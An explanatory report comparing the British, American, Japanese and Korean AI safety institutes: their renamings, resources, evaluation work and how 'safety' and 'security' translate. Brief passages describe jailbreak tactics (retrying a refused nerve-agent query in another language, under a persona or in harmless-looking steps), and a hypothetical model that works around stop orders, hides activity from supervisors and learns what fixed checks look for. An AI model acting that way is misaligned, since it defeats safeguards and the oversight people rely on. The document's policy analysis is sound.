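# Why Japan and South Korea kept the name "AI Safety Institute" when Britain and the United States dropped it

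## The four institutes and what happened to their names

Between November 2023 and November 2024, Britain, the United States, Japan and South Korea each set up a public body called an AI Safety Institute to study and test advanced artificial intelligence. The British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025, and in June 2025 the US Department of Commerce turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Japan and South Korea belonged to the same international network and faced the same models, yet their institutes still had "safety" in their names in the second half of 2026. The two countries may have held to their original task while Britain and America moved on to a different one, or they may never have had a reason to change the name. The name may also be a poor guide to the work, so that an institute can keep it while doing little of the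 testing it suggests. Neither government appears to have explained why it kept the word, so the answer has to come from the tasks the governments set and the work the institutes do.

### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI models and advises the state on the results. Most cannot license or ban a model. Kim Myung-joo, who directs South Korea's institute (Korea AISI), told the news site ZDNet Korea that his institute supplies evidence about risk, and that companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict one of its functions (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*). CAISI likewise works through voluntary agreements with developers, under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

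The British institute was the first of the four. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* stated that the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, now says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks, and that it also develops and tests ways to reduce them.

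Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities, weak safeguards or harmful behaviour. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. In July 2026, for example, CAISI tested how much GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could help with a cyber-attack, what biological dangers it posed and whether a user could get around its safeguards. Z.ai had published the model's weights, the numerical values that make it work, so CAISI could run the tests without asking the company for anything.

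*AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), the Japanese Cabinet Office's draft plan for strengthening Japan's institute, describes red-teaming as looking for an AI system's weak points from the attacker's side. For example, a tester might ask a chatbot how to make a nerve agent and, if it refuses, ask again in another language, while posing as a chemistry teacher, or through a series of small questions that each look harmless. The tester records which attempts succeed.

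Pre-release access lets an institute test a model before the public can use it, so the developer can fix a fault or hold the model back before anyone is harmed. CAISI has agreements for this access with OpenAI and Anthropic. Korea AISI has no assured access, and its director called this the main problem still to solve. He said companies do not let an institute test their models just because it asks. He wants to secure access through diplomacy and legislation while his staff get better at testing.

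### The dates

The sequence runs as follows.

- November 2023: Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in the wake of the AI Safety Summit, which it hosted that month.
- February 2024: Japan set up the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), two months after the then prime minister, Kishida Fumio, gave the instruction. Japan's Cabinet Office dates the US AI Safety Institute to the same month.
- November 2024: South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute on the 27th. In the same month the four bodies joined with counterparts from Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union in a network, which dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its own title in December 2025.
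- 14 February 2025: Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* tied the new name to risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime.
- 3 June 2025: Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI, and presented the change as good for innovation.
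- 1 July 2026: J-AISI's secretariat issued AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026), an introduction to the institute, with the original name on it in both Japanese and English.
- By 8 November 2026: the American body had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).
- 19 November 2026: Kim Myung-joo gave the ZDNet Korea interview as head of the AI Safety Institute, eight days before its second anniversary.

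The second American name change came quietly and did not restore the word "safety." Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported it in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), noting that the center had gone by its 2025 name "until recently" and that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. One of the tasks Lutnick gave CAISI in 2025 was to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards, and the version on the website of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now has "SI standards" instead. Evaluations up to the summer of 2026 carry the name CAISI, and most writing about the center uses it too.

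Sources disagree on some of these dates. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a widely used database of AI policies, wrongly puts the British renaming in January 2025. The government's press release is dated 14 February, and Kyle (2025) confirmed that date for his announcement in a letter of 24 February to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. The founding date of the American institute is less clear. According to the Japanese plan, the November 2023 summit prompted the creation of both the British and the American institutes, but the plan's comparison table gives February 2024 for the American one. The American institute was probably announced first and set up some months later.

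The latest evidence that South Korea's institute has kept its name dates from within days of its second anniversary. For Japan's institute, the latest dated evidence is the July presentation, which would not reflect a name change in the last months of 2026, though nothing suggests there was one.

### Where each body sits

All four institutes belong to the executive side of government, but at very different distances from the top.

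The British institute is now the closest to the centre of government. It spent its first years in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the prime minister broke up in July 2026. Responsibility for AI strategy and for the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet, according to the UK government's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also works from there, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. Comparisons from before the summer, including the Japanese one, show the old department.

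CAISI sits inside NIST, the part of the US Department of Commerce that works on measurement and technical standards. Lutnick's 2025 statement changed its name and tasks but left it there. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed the appointee within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's own director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well. If they are right, the center no longer answers only to NIST. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced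 by House Science* (2026). Without such a law, the administration can largely decide the center's name and tasks, which helps to explain how the name could change twice in about seventeen months.

J-AISI is harder to classify because it is partly an organisation and partly a forum for ministries and agencies. Its secretariat sits in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency overseen by the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. Alongside the secretariat, AISI Japan lists twelve ministries and agencies, from the police to the agriculture ministry, and five research bodies, including IPA. A liaison council of these ministries, run by the Cabinet Office, works out the government's policy on AI safety. A steering committee then sets J-AISI's own programme. The institute's director, Murakami Akiko, chairs that committee and is also an executive at the insurance group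 Sompo. In December 2025 a policy group in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party asked for the Cabinet Office to become a joint supervisor of the institute and to help fund it through regular grants. By April 2026 the Cabinet Office had listed the proposal for study, noting that it would need a change in the law.

Korea AISI is a subsidiary of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state research laboratory, and works alongside the Ministry of Science and ICT. Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party member of the National Assembly's science committee, argues that a unit inside ETRI will struggle to recruit specialists and to evaluate independently. Lee wants the Assembly to amend the AI Basic Act so that the institute controls its own budget and appointments. Lee is an advocate for this change, but the staffing figures Lee obtained give the argument some support.

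### Staff, money and computing

Those figures are one of two sets that allow a comparison across countries. Lee's office got them from the science ministry and Korea AISI, and Kim Dong-won (2026) reported them in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* on 28 September 2026. The other set is the Japanese Cabinet Office's comparison of J-AISI with the British and American bodies, from 7 April 2026, which leaves out South Korea. Lee's office and the Cabinet Office both wanted more resources for their own country's institute, so each had a reason to pick numbers that made it look small.

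| | Britain | United States | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, from Japan's Cabinet Office | over 200 in September 2025 (target 300) | about 30 in 2024 (target 80) | 31, including people who hold other posts | not covered |
| Staff, from Kim Dong-won | about 200 | 34 (target 80) | 31 (target 60 in 2026, later 200) | 7 in the evaluation office |
| Specialists or evaluators | 90 specialists in 2025; over 100 technical staff in 2026 | no separate count | no separate count | 6 technical evaluators |
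| Budget, from Japan's Cabinet Office | £100 million at the start | $10 million in 2024 | ¥380 million, from a supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 | not covered |
| Budget, from Kim Dong-won | ₩121.6 billion | ₩23.2 billion | over ₩80 billion, after a supplementary budget | ₩8.9 billion in 2026 |
| Computing | priority access to national computing worth £1.5 billion | no figure | a dedicated test facility in preparation | 5 GPU servers, 2 of them rented |

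The Japanese money is the least safe to compare. The ¥380 million in the Cabinet Office's table comes from one supplementary budget, a top-up that the government passes outside the regular yearly one. The next supplementary budget, for fiscal 2025, set aside ¥8.8 billion to strengthen J-AISI, some 23 times as much, and this is evidently what lies behind the Korean figure of over ₩80 billion. It is also one-off money, and not all of it stays in the institute. Part pays another state laboratory, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, for research on the safety of robots that work beside people. So J-AISI had about a quarter of CAISI's budget, or more than three times as much, depending on which year's top-up one counts. Only regular funding would settle which is nearer the truth, and regular funding is what the party's policy group was asking for. (The ¥8.8 billion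 and South Korea's ₩8.9 billion look like twins, but a yen is worth roughly nine won.)

The British £100 million is a starting budget for an unstated number of years, while the ₩121.6 billion appears in a list of yearly budgets. Sources also disagree on the American figure. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), House members asking for more money put CAISI's share at $10 million of the $55 million that Congress gave NIST for AI work. The think tank IFP puts the center's operating budget at $15 million. Lee's figures probably rest on something like the higher number, since they give Britain a little over five times the American sum. The Associated Press reckoned that $10 million is about an eighth of the British budget, which makes the British budget about $80 million, or a little over five times $15 million. IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry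 out the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan gives it, which is about what Britain already spends.

Headcounts also mislead. J-AISI's 31 people include staff on loan from IPA and the research institute RIKEN who keep their other jobs, and the Cabinet Office does not count how many of the 31 test models. The Cabinet Office itself judged that the institute lacked the research staff to build evaluation tools and run evaluations on its own. Growth will not necessarily fix this. In spring 2026 the Cabinet Office was trying to borrow thirteen officials from ministries, usually for one or two years. Three were to handle administration, one to deal with foreign institutes, five to work on guidelines for fields such as health care and finance, three to cover security and one to survey how people use AI. J-AISI was also hiring engineers and researchers directly. South Korea's figure understates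 its institute's size, since Lee's seven people are only the evaluation office. Comparing six evaluators with the more than a hundred technical staff at Britain's institute is fairer than comparing those seven people with Britain's 200, though not every technical employee in London spends the day testing models.

The figures for the institutes' computing resources have no common unit. The £1.5 billion is the value of a national resource to which the British institute has priority access, and it does not show how much of that resource the institute uses. South Korea's figure is five servers that evaluators can use directly, which Lee's office considers too few to test models with trillions of parameters thoroughly. The director of Korea AISI expects the shortage to get worse because tests of whether a model can carry out a cyber-attack now need more computing time. Evaluators used to give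 the model separate security puzzles, but now they need to watch it find a weakness, get into a system and reach a goal, in long runs repeated many times.

None of these corrections closes the gap between Britain and South Korea, which is wide on every measure in the table, but Japan and the United States could rank in either order.

### Five questions to ask of any institute

An institute's size indicates its capacity. Asking the same five questions about each institute helps establish what it does with that capacity and whether the word "safety" fits.

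1. Which models does it test? An institute may work on the most advanced systems from American and Chinese companies, on products from its own country's firms, or on whatever it can download. Open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 are open to every institute, so tests of those alone are weak evidence of good relations with the leading developers.

2. Which hazards does it test for? Help with weapons and hacking is one kind of danger, and offensive or false answers in the local language are another. The skills do not carry over. Kim Myung-joo gave the example that judging an AI that helps people to make dangerous chemicals takes different expertise from judging one that makes teenagers addicted. Two institutes can both report that they evaluate safety and have almost no tests in common.

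3. What access does it have? Testing a finished product through the same interface as any customer is the shallowest kind. Testing before release is more useful, and testing a version with the safeguards removed shows what the model could do if someone broke them. Lee's office doubts that Korea AISI's equipment is enough for thorough tests of a model without safeguards, so access can depend on hardware as well as on a developer's permission.

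4. How many people do the testing? Total staff is the figure that governments like to announce, and the Japanese and Korean numbers above are a reason to look past it to the evaluators.

5. What does it publish? A guide that tells companies how to test their own systems is a useful thing, but it is not a test result. An institute that publishes its results, with the name of the model and the method, lets outsiders check the work. Publication can also stop while the testing goes on. In August 2026 members of Congress began to ask why CAISI no longer made public its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in November the Associated Press still described the center as having stopped publishing its research.

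## What "safety" and "security" mean in English, Japanese and Korean

Japanese and Korean both distinguish safety from security, but they divide the two ideas differently from English, and Japanese does so partly with words borrowed from English. The distinction matters because keeping a name shows something about a government's intentions only if the government had another name to choose. If each language had only one word for both ideas, neither country could have copied Britain's change.

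### Harm and attack in English

Engineers usually use "safety" for protection from accidents and "security" for protection from people who mean harm. At an airport, runway lights are for safety and baggage scanners are for security. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) make the same distinction for AI in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. They define an AI system as safe if it avoids causing unintended harm, even when its inputs, goals or surroundings are uncertain, and as secure if it withstands deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

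A message sent over a noisy line illustrates the difference between safety and security. Noise can garble the message, so the sender attaches a checksum, a number that the receiver recalculates to detect changes. A spy can alter the message and attach a new checksum to match, so the sender also needs a code that depends on a secret key. Noise and tampering can both leave the receiver with a wrong message, but only the key protects against someone who is trying to get round the defence.

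The test is clear enough in theory, but policymakers do not keep to it when they use either word. Lin and colleagues use "security" to mean protecting the AI system itself. The British government had weapons, cyber-attacks and crime in mind when it put "Security" in its institute's name, so it meant protecting the public from attackers who might use an AI model as a tool. A terrorist who gets advice from a chatbot has not attacked the chatbot, so this case hardly fits the computer scientists' meaning of security, though it is central to the British one.

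"Safety" also has a broad sense. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by an international panel of experts, counts stopping people from using AI for "nefarious purposes" as part of safety. Lin and colleagues trace this breadth to the field's early years. From the mid-2000s, researchers worried about future systems far more capable than people, and "AI safety" came to mean protecting humanity from such systems. As the list of dangers grew, some researchers kept using it as a general term. This broad sense already covered much of what Britain now calls security.

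Safety and security also overlap in practice. If a hacker takes over a self-driving car and crashes it, a security failure has caused a safety failure. Qi and colleagues (2024) conclude in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that a system often has to be secure before it can be safe. They also note that their distinction between the two matched the definitions the British institute was using at the time. So the institute was already working with both ideas before its name changed in 2025.

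### Anzen, sēfuti and sekyuriti in Japanese

The everyday Japanese word for safety is *anzen*, which people use for roads, food and travel. *Anzensei* is the quality of being safe. National security is *anzen hoshō*, literally "guarantee of safety", and the phrase appears in the Japanese name of the government's National Security Secretariat. Japanese has also borrowed *sēfuti* and *sekyuriti* from English. *Sekyuriti* is common, mostly for computers and buildings.

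J-AISI's whole name is English in Japanese script, including *sēfuti* for "safety" and *insutityūto* for "institute", although ordinary Japanese words were available throughout. Its staff use *sēfuti* alongside older words such as *anzen*. Hiramoto Kenji, the deputy director, told a seminar in July 2024 that innovation and *sēfuti* are the two wheels of a cart, and that people need *sēfuti* to develop and use AI with *anshin*, or peace of mind (Hiramoto (2024), in *AI 規制について*). The director, Murakami Akiko, used *anzensei* in the title of a talk on AI's risks (Murakami (2025), in *AIのリスクと安全性*). The loanword seems to name the institute and its field, while the older words describe the field's purpose.

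The word *anshin*, the feeling that one has nothing to worry about, makes official Japanese English easy to misread. An August 2025 presentation from AISI Japan uses the pair *anzen, anshin* for the aims of the Hiroshima AI Process, the set of international AI principles that Japan launched in 2023. The usual phrase in the institute's English documents is "safe, secure, and reliable AI", where "secure" is most likely a translation of *anshin* and has little to do with attackers. In a slide deck by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025), "ensuring AI safety and security" is a heading from the government's innovation strategy, which covers governance, safety, false information and intellectual property. The heading does not signal a turn towards national security like Britain's.

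J-AISI has an official definition of AI safety, which appears in the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). AI safety is a state, founded on a human-centred approach, that has five elements:

- safety and fairness, to reduce the risks to society from the use of AI, which may be physical, psychological or economic;
- privacy, to prevent improper use of personal data;
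- security, to deal with weaknesses in AI systems and attacks from outside;
- transparency, so that people can check a system and get adequate information about it.

J-AISI's definition awkwardly uses "safety" for both the whole subject and one of its five elements. Security is another of the five, so renaming the body the AI Security Institute would have named it after only one part of its subject.

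It is less clear whether J-AISI counts national security as part of AI safety. The same report describes the United States as having widened the scope of AI safety to include it, which suggests that J-AISI does not regard it as part of the ordinary meaning. Yet the National Security Secretariat and the defence ministry are both among the government bodies that take part in J-AISI. According to the report, "AI security" still has no consistent definition. J-AISI held four meetings with experts between February 2025 and January 2026 to work out what the term covers. They discussed how to protect AI systems from cyber-attack and how to find weaknesses in social systems that have AI built into them. This is the usual Japanese sense of *sekyuriti*, which does not include terrorists' use of chatbots.

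### Anjeon, boan and anbo in Korean

Korean has three words where English has two. *Anjeon* is safety, as in food safety or safety on building sites. *Boan* is the protection of information, systems and premises, such as the work of a company's IT security department. *Anbo* is national security, and is short for *anjeon bojang*, "guarantee of safety", the equivalent of the Japanese *anzen hoshō*. English uses "security" for both *boan* and *anbo*, so anyone translating the British institute's new name into Korean has to decide which the British government meant.

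In the September 2026 article about the institutes' staffing, Kim Dong-won calls the British body the AI *anbo* institute and the Korean one the AI *anjeon* institute. Two years earlier, Korean researchers called the British, American and Japanese bodies *anjeon* institutes, as in a 2024 report by Yoo, Noh and colleagues at a state software-policy institute. Korean newspaper readers therefore see a sharper contrast than English readers do, since the British institute appears to deal with defending the state and the Korean one with protecting the public. Korea AISI's director, Kim Myung-joo, seems less struck by the difference. In the same article he refers to all the countries' bodies as AI *anjeon* institutes, and says that Britain leads in evaluation and that his own institute is trying to catch up.

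Korea AISI has no counterpart to J-AISI's five-part definition of AI safety. The institute's description of itself lists its work but does not define the term. The closest thing with legal force is the institute's purpose under the AI Basic Act, which the news site CoinGeek translates as protecting people's lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI and maintaining the foundation of trust in a society that uses it. That purpose covers who and what the institute should protect, but does not specify which risks count.

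The most useful account of the Korean terms is *AI 안전의 개념과 범위* ("Definition and Scope of AI Safety") by Yoo, Noh and Cho, since two of the three worked at Korea AISI, though it is their own analysis and not the institute's policy. It defines AI *anjeon* narrowly as a technical standard under which developers remove hazards and build in protections so that a system does no harm when people use it. Its broad definition is a state of being adequately prepared, through technology and institutions, for the hazards that affect an AI system and for the damage that follows its use. This includes deliberate misuse and companies' responsibility for physical, economic and social harm. According to the paper, international discussion has moved towards the broad definition. It defines *boan* separately, as protecting an AI system from interference such as a cyber-attack or the theft of its code and weights.

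*Anbo* is not on their list of terms that people confuse with AI safety, but it is part of the institute's work. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Policy* lists "national security risk response" as a core duty. For this duty, staff collect information about AI risks from a national-security perspective, assess the weaknesses that AI creates in national infrastructure and develop countermeasures. The institute's *Organization* chart assigns the job to the section for policy and international collaboration, not to the section that evaluates models. Lee Jeong-heon, the lawmaker who wants the institute to control its own budget, also sees no conflict between the words. Lee calls for an AI *anbo* system and proposes to build it by strengthening the *anjeon* institute.

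The AI Basic Act does not apply to AI that serves only national defence or national security, according to a summary on the legal-directory site Chambers. An institute can therefore study threats to the state under the Act, even though the Act does not cover the state's own military AI.

### Do few languages separate the words?

When Britain announced its change, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, wrote in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that English is one of the few languages that distinguish safety from security, and that Chinese uses *ānquán* for both. The claim has some support, since German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad* also cover both ideas. France's institute has *sécurité* in its title, which an English speaker could fairly translate either way.

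Japanese and Korean can both distinguish safety from security. Japanese *anzen* and Korean *anjeon* are the same word as Chinese *ānquán*. All three come from the same two Chinese characters, and the Japanese and Korean terms for national security grew out of this word. But for computer security, Japanese officials say *sekyuriti* and Korean officials say *boan*, so either language could easily have expressed Britain's change of name. A Japanese version of the new British name would replace one loanword with another, and the abbreviation AISI would stay the same, as it did in Britain.

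### Four hard cases

The differences matter most for dangers that do not fit neatly under one word. The table gives the best-fitting word in each language. The English choices are based on Lin and colleagues' test and the broader policy usage, the Japanese on J-AISI's definition, and the Korean on Yoo, Noh and Cho's scheme and everyday usage.

| | English | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone make a pathogen | safety or security | *sēfuti*; *anzen hoshō* if the state is the target | *anjeon* and *anbo*; *boan* for a broken safeguard |
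| A hiring tool is biased | safety, if at all | *sēfuti*, as fairness | *anjeon* |
| An agent leaks data by mistake | safety by intent, security by result | *sēfuti*, as privacy or security | *boan*, and *anjeon* in the broad sense |
| A model resists control | safety, and more and more security | *sēfuti*, with no element that names it | *anjeon*, as a malfunction |

Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a virus more dangerous, and a user who means harm gets the answer by posing as a vaccine researcher. In English this is a security matter, both because of the user's intent and because the user got round a safeguard. It is also a safety matter in the broad sense used in the *International AI Safety Report*. The choice of word can change how a tester scores the result. A tester concerned with safety would ask how much damage the answer could do, and might not be worried if it were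 in any textbook. Qi and colleagues point out that security work often focuses less on the kind of harm and more on protecting the particular system, so a tester with that outlook would count the bypass as a failure whatever the answer contained.

J-AISI's definition covers both views under one heading, since the illness is a physical risk to society and the bypass is an attack from outside. In Korea the danger of a biological attack is a matter of *anbo*, but the six evaluators who test for it work at the *anjeon* institute. Kim reports that they test whether models give dangerous biological information, whether models could help with hacking and whether a user can get round the safeguards. The British institute tests for much the same things in the name of security, so the choice of name makes almost no difference in this case.

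A company uses AI to rank job applicants, and the tool marks down women because it learned from past decisions that did the same. No ordinary meaning of "security" covers this, because nobody attacked anything. Lin and colleagues count built-in bias as a safety problem, but many English speakers would call it unfair rather than unsafe, and the British institute has dropped bias from its scope.

The Japanese and Korean terms can both cover a biased hiring tool, with some strain. J-AISI's definition lists fairness beside safety, which suggests that its drafters did not think *sēfuti* in the narrow sense would cover discrimination. Yoo, Noh and Cho include bias even in their narrow definition, and the legal scholar Kim Yun-myeong (2024), in *AI 안전을 위한 규제와 거버넌스*, likewise treats unbiased results as part of AI *anjeon*. The AI Basic Act is less clear. In the translation published by CSET, a Georgetown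 University research centre, as *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), AI used for employment decisions counts as "high-impact". But the Act's definition of high impact lists safety and fundamental rights separately, and a rejected applicant's complaint is about rights. The Korean institute's statutory purpose covers life, body, property and trust, and only "trust" easily covers the hiring tool. So a Korean official could defend either treating bias testing as *anjeon* work or leaving it to somebody else.

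Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, has access to a company's files and attaches a confidential customer list to the wrong email. Under Lin and colleagues' test this is a safety failure, because nobody intended it. An IT department would call it a security breach. It would also count as one under the international standard that Yoo, Noh and Cho cite for security, which requires a system to give people only the data access they are entitled to, whether or not anyone intended the breach. Korean speakers would call it a problem of *boan* (security). Yet Yoo, Noh and Cho list leaks of personal information among the wider social risks of AI, alongside job losses and copyright infringement, which also makes it a matter of *anjeon* (safety) in the broad sense. In Japan the leak falls under privacy if the list contains personal data and under security if a weakness in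 the agent caused it, and J-AISI can treat it as part of its work in either case.

A model may resist control by working around an instruction to stop, or by hiding what it is doing from the people who supervise it. Lin and colleagues put misaligned objectives under safety, since the developers did not want the behaviour. But their test sorts dangers by human intent, and here the system itself behaves like the spy in the message example. A fixed check will fail if the model can learn what it looks for, so testers need the methods of security even though there is no human attacker. The Center for AI Policy feared that the British change would leave out this kind of danger, and compared a focus on misuse with worrying about who the pilot is while ignoring the state of the aircraft. The fear looks overdone on this point, because Kim Dong-won's article lists autonomous behaviour among the risks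 that the British institute evaluates.

Yoo, Noh and Cho classify loss of control as a malfunction, alongside bias and faulty products. They also want early research on whether AI agents could copy themselves and whether people could still control them. J-AISI's definition has no element for loss of control, which would have to be covered by the human-centred approach or the general reference to physical and other risks. The Japanese definition gives testers less guidance on this than on the other three examples, although "safety", which J-AISI has in its name, is the word English-speaking researchers first used for this worry.

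### What translation cannot explain

Language gives Japan and South Korea a small reason to keep the name. "Security" is a convenient word for a British minister because it can refer to hackers, terrorists and hostile states at once. Korean has no such word. A Korean AI *boan* institute would sound like a place that protects computers, and an AI *anbo* institute like part of the defence establishment, so the government would have had to choose between them. In Japan, *sekyuriti* would also have suggested computer protection. The change would therefore have committed either country to a more definite role than it did Britain. This reason is an inference from the vocabulary.

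The unchanged names also create different expectations. *Anjeon* is an ordinary word that Koreans already associate with the state's duty to protect them from bad food and unsafe buildings, so Korea AISI's name creates an expectation that the institute might not be able to meet. *Sēfuti* comes with fewer expectations, and J-AISI's commitments under that name depend more on how the institute defines it.

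Vocabulary does not explain the American case. The United States dropped "safety" without replacing it with "security", and Japanese and Korean have ordinary words for standards and innovation. Nor does vocabulary explain why Japan and South Korea kept "safety" at home while working abroad under a title without it, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The languages had not changed since 2023 either, when Britain had both words available and chose "safety".

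## What changed in the British and American institutes after the renaming

Britain could have chosen "security" in 2023, so its ministers must have had a reason for switching to it in 2025. That reason also affects how to interpret the names Japan and South Korea kept. If the British and American institutes changed their work along with their names, the older name may indicate that the Japanese and Korean institutes still do the earlier kind of work, but if the work stayed much the same, the name is weak evidence of what they do.

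### Kyle's reasons for the British change

Peter Kyle explained the new name in the press release and a speech in Munich on 14 February 2025, and in a letter and a written statement to Parliament on 24 February. Each time, his main reason was the danger of AI-assisted weapons, hacking and crime. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he also argued that businesses will use AI only if they can trust it, so reducing the risks would help growth.

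The UK government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle told the Munich audience that the institute's staff were scientists and "not politicians", and that the new name matched what most people would expect them to be doing. He seems to have wanted to protect the institute from the charge of policing opinions. In the letter to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle explained that his own department was dealing with bias. The department had a scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and a programme on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that organisations adopt AI responsibly.

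Ministers described the change as both a fresh start and no change at all. Kyle said in the press release that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change," and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. But the press release also announced a "revitalised" institute with new tasks. Both accounts could be true if the institute had done little work on bias before the renaming. Kyle's written statement to Parliament, headed *AI Security Institute*, supports this reading. He wrote that the team's work "doesn't centre on" free speech or bias, which describes what staff were already doing, and that the new name better reflected the priorities they had always had.

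The British institute did take on new tasks, though. A criminal misuse team, set up with the Home Office, would study crimes such as using AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory on scientific abilities with both civilian and military uses. Kyle instructed it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers had published the weights.

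He also kept loss of human control among the institute's concerns, though it is the danger hardest to describe as security in the everyday sense. He said in Munich that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be "catastrophic". In his letter to Onwurah he repeated a warning from the *International AI Safety Report* that some risks may come from the models themselves and not from people misusing them.

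### The British institute's research since then

In his speech, Kyle also described what the institute had been doing under its old name. He reported that models had steadily improved over the previous 18 months at the abilities most relevant to national security. In 2024 they had reached PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time, and the institute's testers had got round the safeguards of every model they tried. The institute was therefore already testing for weapons-related knowledge and weak safeguards before the renaming, which supports Hogarth's account.

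Hacking is now one of the AI Security Institute's most visible subjects. In July 2026 the institute published tests of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It used narrow tasks, which test one hacking skill at a time at four levels of difficulty, and cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into through a long series of steps. The two models performed about as well as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. A shorter gap gives defenders less time to fix weaknesses that closed models can exploit before anyone can download a model that does the same.

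The AI Security Institute also studied subjects other than attackers. Its study of how conversational AI changes people's minds, based on large-scale experiments, appeared in the journal *Science*. Persuasion goes beyond weapons and hacking, but Kyle's talk of protecting "democratic values" is broad enough to include it. The institute also lists alignment and control among the solutions it works on. Alignment means getting a model to pursue what its developers want, and control means preventing a model from doing harm even if it is not aligned. Both belong to the older, broader idea of AI safety. The institute says its research into solutions includes more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers.

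The institute seems to have kept its access to leading AI systems. It still lists testing them before their public release as part of its work, and it has signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind. It also claims "priority access to top models", though in a passage meant to attract job applicants. Developers still take part voluntarily, and Kyle assured them in Munich that the tests were not a barrier to market access.

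The institute's openness is harder to judge. When Kyle told it to test models from every country, he said it could not discuss those results publicly and would share them with allies instead. By 2026, however, it was publishing results on named Chinese models. The developers had published these models' weights or promised to, so the institute had less need to protect confidential company information than when a developer shows it an unreleased product.

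### Lutnick's reasons and the American task list

Howard Lutnick's reasons were more political. The U.S. Department of Commerce called the new center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its headline. CIO Dive, a trade news site, quoted Lutnick as complaining that people had used "censorship and regulations" for too long "under the guise of national security", and promising that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He also wanted the center to find weaknesses and threats in American and foreign AI systems. In an opinion piece for Harvard's Kennedy School the next day, Carvao (2025) called the language "somewhat contradictory", since Lutnick expected the center to uphold national security standards but promised that they would not limit innovators.

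The list of tasks is a better guide than the statement. On NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the center has six:

- write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security;
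- compare American systems with those of adversaries, and follow the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition;
- look for security weaknesses, hidden backdoors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office on evaluations;
- represent American interests abroad, including against regulation that the administration considers burdensome.

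The words "safety" and "bias" do not appear in the center's tasks. Its national-security evaluations must concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which seems to leave little room for dangers that researchers expect but have not yet shown. Loss of control is not on the list, whereas Kyle mentioned it in Munich and wrote to a parliamentary committee about it. Two of the six tasks concern rival countries' AI, which goes well beyond the British change.

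Judging by the version that the science-policy organisation SSTI published in June 2025, the first task is almost unchanged, apart from "SI" in place of "AI" and a shorter description of the NIST staff involved. The second renaming had little to do with the center's work. According to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), President Trump announced in late September 2026 that the government would officially call the technology superintelligence because "artificial" did not describe it accurately. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) attributes the new label to an effort to improve AI's image. The National Security Agency's AI unit was also renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center.

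### The tests of Chinese models

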